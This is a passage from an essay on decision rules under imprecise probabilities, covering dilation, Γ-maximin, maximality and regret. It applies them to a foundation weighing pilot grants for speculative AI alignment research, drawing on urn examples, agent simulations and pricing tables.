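This no longer holds with a set of probabilities, because of dilation, in which the range of a probability widens whatever the evidence turns out to be. Roger White's painted coin, described earlier, is an example. The pilot doesn't cause dilation, since a bad result narrows the range.

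*Can free evidence be bad?* (Bradley and Steele, 2016) shows how dilation can make information unwelcome. Two urns hold ten marbles each. Ten of the twenty marbles are black and ten are white, but nobody knows how the colours are divided between the urns. A fair coin decides which urn someone will draw from. The chance of black is exactly one half, so a bet that wins 3 on black and loses 1 on white has an expected value of 1. If you find out which urn the coin picked, then whichever it is, the chance of black could be anything from 0 to 100 percent, and the bet's expected value could be anything from −1 to 3.

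Under Γ-maximin, you would take the bet before finding out and refuse it afterwards. If you foresee this, you should be willing to pay any amount below 1 to avoid being told.

A foundation could face the same problem. Suppose a safety method works on exactly one of two types of AI system. Companies are equally likely to build either type, and nobody knows which type the method suits. The method costs 1 and returns 4 if it works, so its expected net value is 1 on every probability function. A foundation using Γ-maximin would nevertheless reject the method after reading a free report on which type companies will build.

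This is puzzling because, by Good's theorem, an agent who used any single function in the set would favour learning. Bradley and Steele explain it by imagining the set as a committee. One member, Mrs. Black, thinks all the black marbles are in the first urn. If she were in charge, she would want to know which urn it was, and would bet only if it was the first. But the committee follows its most pessimistic member and will refuse the bet whichever urn it turns out to be, so she would rather the committee didn't find out.

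Under maximality, the committee may either take or refuse the bet once it knows the urn. Mrs. Black can't predict which it will do, so to her, learning could be worth anything from −0.5 to 1.5, compared with 1 for betting without the information, and neither option dominates. Bradley and Steele prove that maximality always permits looking at free evidence, although it sometimes also permits paying to avoid it. The same holds for E-admissibility. They think no plausible rule for sets can do better, and propose that rationality requires only that avoiding free evidence is never compulsory, a weaker condition that Γ-maximin still fails.

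The result counts in favour of maximality, but maximality only permits a foundation's staff to look at the evidence. They could throw away a free and relevant report without breaking the rule, and the foundation may want a stricter one.

Evidence about S doesn't cause this problem for Γ-maximin when R is the alternative. Whatever a free pilot shows, the funder will choose something worth at least 2 on every function, so running the pilot can't leave them worse off than choosing R immediately. The danger is greater for grants whose odds are already precise. Replacing sets with another account of uncertainty doesn't necessarily remove the danger, since Eva and Stern find in *Comparative Opinion Loss* that a much broader class of theories allows something like dilation.

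### The Learning Trap

In July 2026, the competition for criticisms of DiGiovanni's argument prompted *The Learning Trap* (dan.pandori, 2026), which simulates how agents with imprecise beliefs learn. Anthropic's AI model Claude Fable 5 wrote the essay and the code. dan.pandori, a software engineer, chose the line of argument and reproduced the results.

At each step in the main simulation, agents choose one of ten projects or a safe option worth zero. Each project has a fixed value per step, drawn from a bell curve with mean zero and standard deviation 1, so about half do harm. An agent that chooses a project gets a noisy reading of its value. There are 300 runs of 500 steps each.

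| Agent | How it chooses | Average total value |
|---|---|---|
| Precise | Uses one prior, and acts when a value sampled from its beliefs beats zero | about 661 |
| Free-picker | Uses a set of priors, and picks at random among options that no rival excludes | about 670 |
| Defaulter | Uses the same set, and acts only if a project's lowest expected value is above zero | 0 |
| Random | Picks any project | near 0 |

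The difference between the first two agents is within the noise. The free-picker starts with eleven permitted options and has fewer than two on average by step 100. The defaulter never acts, either in these runs or in a harsher version where the average project does harm and the readings are noisier. The precise agent and the free-picker still do well in the harsher version.

The essay concludes that indecision does little harm in itself, and that the harm comes from treating the safe option as the default. That is a fair criticism of Bewley's rule applied one step at a time. But the defaulter's score follows directly from the setup. Its priors have means from −1.5 to 1.5, so the lowest expected value of every project starts below zero, and an agent that never acts never gets a reading that could raise it. The defaulter also ignores how it could later use what it might learn. A funder who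 plans ahead can do better even under Γ-maximin, as the two-round pilot shows.

The free-picker does well because it gets feedback on its actual goal after each step, and because its mistakes are small and reversible. In a second simulation without feedback, agents choose once between two actions with equal and opposite values, and the evidence favours neither. Over 200,000 trials, acting on a best guess did no better than tossing a coin. Speculative agendas fall between these two cases. A pilot gives some feedback, but nobody can observe whether the finished theory prevents a catastrophe until a dangerous system exists.

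In the essay's third model, an agent chooses between staying in a familiar field, worth 1 per step, and entering an unfamiliar one. The new field is worth 2 per step if it turns out well; otherwise the agent suffers a single loss of 50 and returns to the familiar field. Over $T$ steps, exploring is better if the chance that the new field turns out well is above $51/(T+51)$. That threshold is 84 percent for 10 steps, 34 percent for 100 and 9 percent for 500. If the chance could be anything from 15 to 90 percent, exploring is better on every probability function once $T$ exceeds 289. If the lowest chance is 0.1 percent, as it is for S, this requires about 51,000 steps.

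DiGiovanni replied that he had never recommended inaction, since people can choose for other reasons when total consequences don't settle the choice. He also pointed out that finding some new considerations is much easier than finding all those that could make an action harmful, and that nobody knows how large $T$ is. The essay acknowledges that its environments are far simpler than real decisions, and that in the third model everything relevant is revealed on first contact.

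### How many rounds are left

For alignment research, $T$ may be small. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (November 2026) forecast that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. They give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Their main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up progress at one company. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) surveys others who have shortened their forecasts, but notes that many sceptics remain.

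If each pilot takes six months, a foundation that starts in January 2027 will finish two rounds at the end of the year. By then, the systems the theory is supposed to make safe may already exist. In that case, waiting reduces the payoff, and the optimists lose the most. A funder who minimises maximum regret should skip a free pilot and fund S at once if the delay would reduce the payoff by more than about a fifth.

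Γ-maximin allows much more delay because it judges the plan by its worst-case function, on which S was unlikely to succeed anyway. With free pilots, the two-round plan beats R on every function as long as S keeps a tenth of its payoff. The funder could also save time by running both pilots at once, but would then always pay for the second, and each pilot would have to cost less than 0.029 units instead of 0.055.

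Faster AI research could also allow more rounds, but mainly rounds that test the mathematics rather than its application to real systems.

### When to make a small exploratory grant

The table gives the most the funder may pay under each rule for a single pilot, assuming the pilot has the original accuracy and delay causes no loss. The whole grant yields 2 if it goes to R, so a price of 0.2 equals the yield from a tenth of the grant.

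| Rule | Highest price for one pilot |
|---|---|
| Expected value, $p$ = 1% | 0.69 |
| Expected value, $p$ = 2.15% | 1.44 |
| Expected value, $p$ = 5.05% | 0.81 |
| Γ-maximin | 0 |
| α-maximin, α = 0.25 | 1.35 |
| Minimax regret | 1.65 |
| E-admissibility (permits, doesn't require) | 1.47 |
| Maximality (permits, doesn't require) | 1.88 |

At a price of 0.2, a pilot is easy to defend under every rule except Γ-maximin. It is most valuable to funders near the break-even probability, because either result would change their choice by a wide margin. Funders who disagree about whether to back S can therefore agree to pay for a pilot. A funder who puts the probability of success at 1 percent and one who puts it at 5.05 percent would each pay three times this price.

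A funder who follows Γ-maximin can justify only very cheap exploration. Even a test that revealed for certain whether S would succeed would be worth 0.098, about 5 percent of what R yields. Within that budget, a strict test is better than an encouraging one. If a doomed agenda had only a 1 percent chance of passing, one good result would raise the lowest chance of success to 7.4 percent, and a single pilot would be worth up to 0.058. If the lowest chance of success is zero, the funder can't justify paying for any pilot.

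Under maximality, the funder should decide before the pilot begins how it will respond to each result. If it doesn't, maximality permits a later panel to fund S after a bad result or R after a good one, and the pilot money may be wasted. A grant agreement removes that risk if it releases the main grant only after two good results and sends the money to R otherwise.
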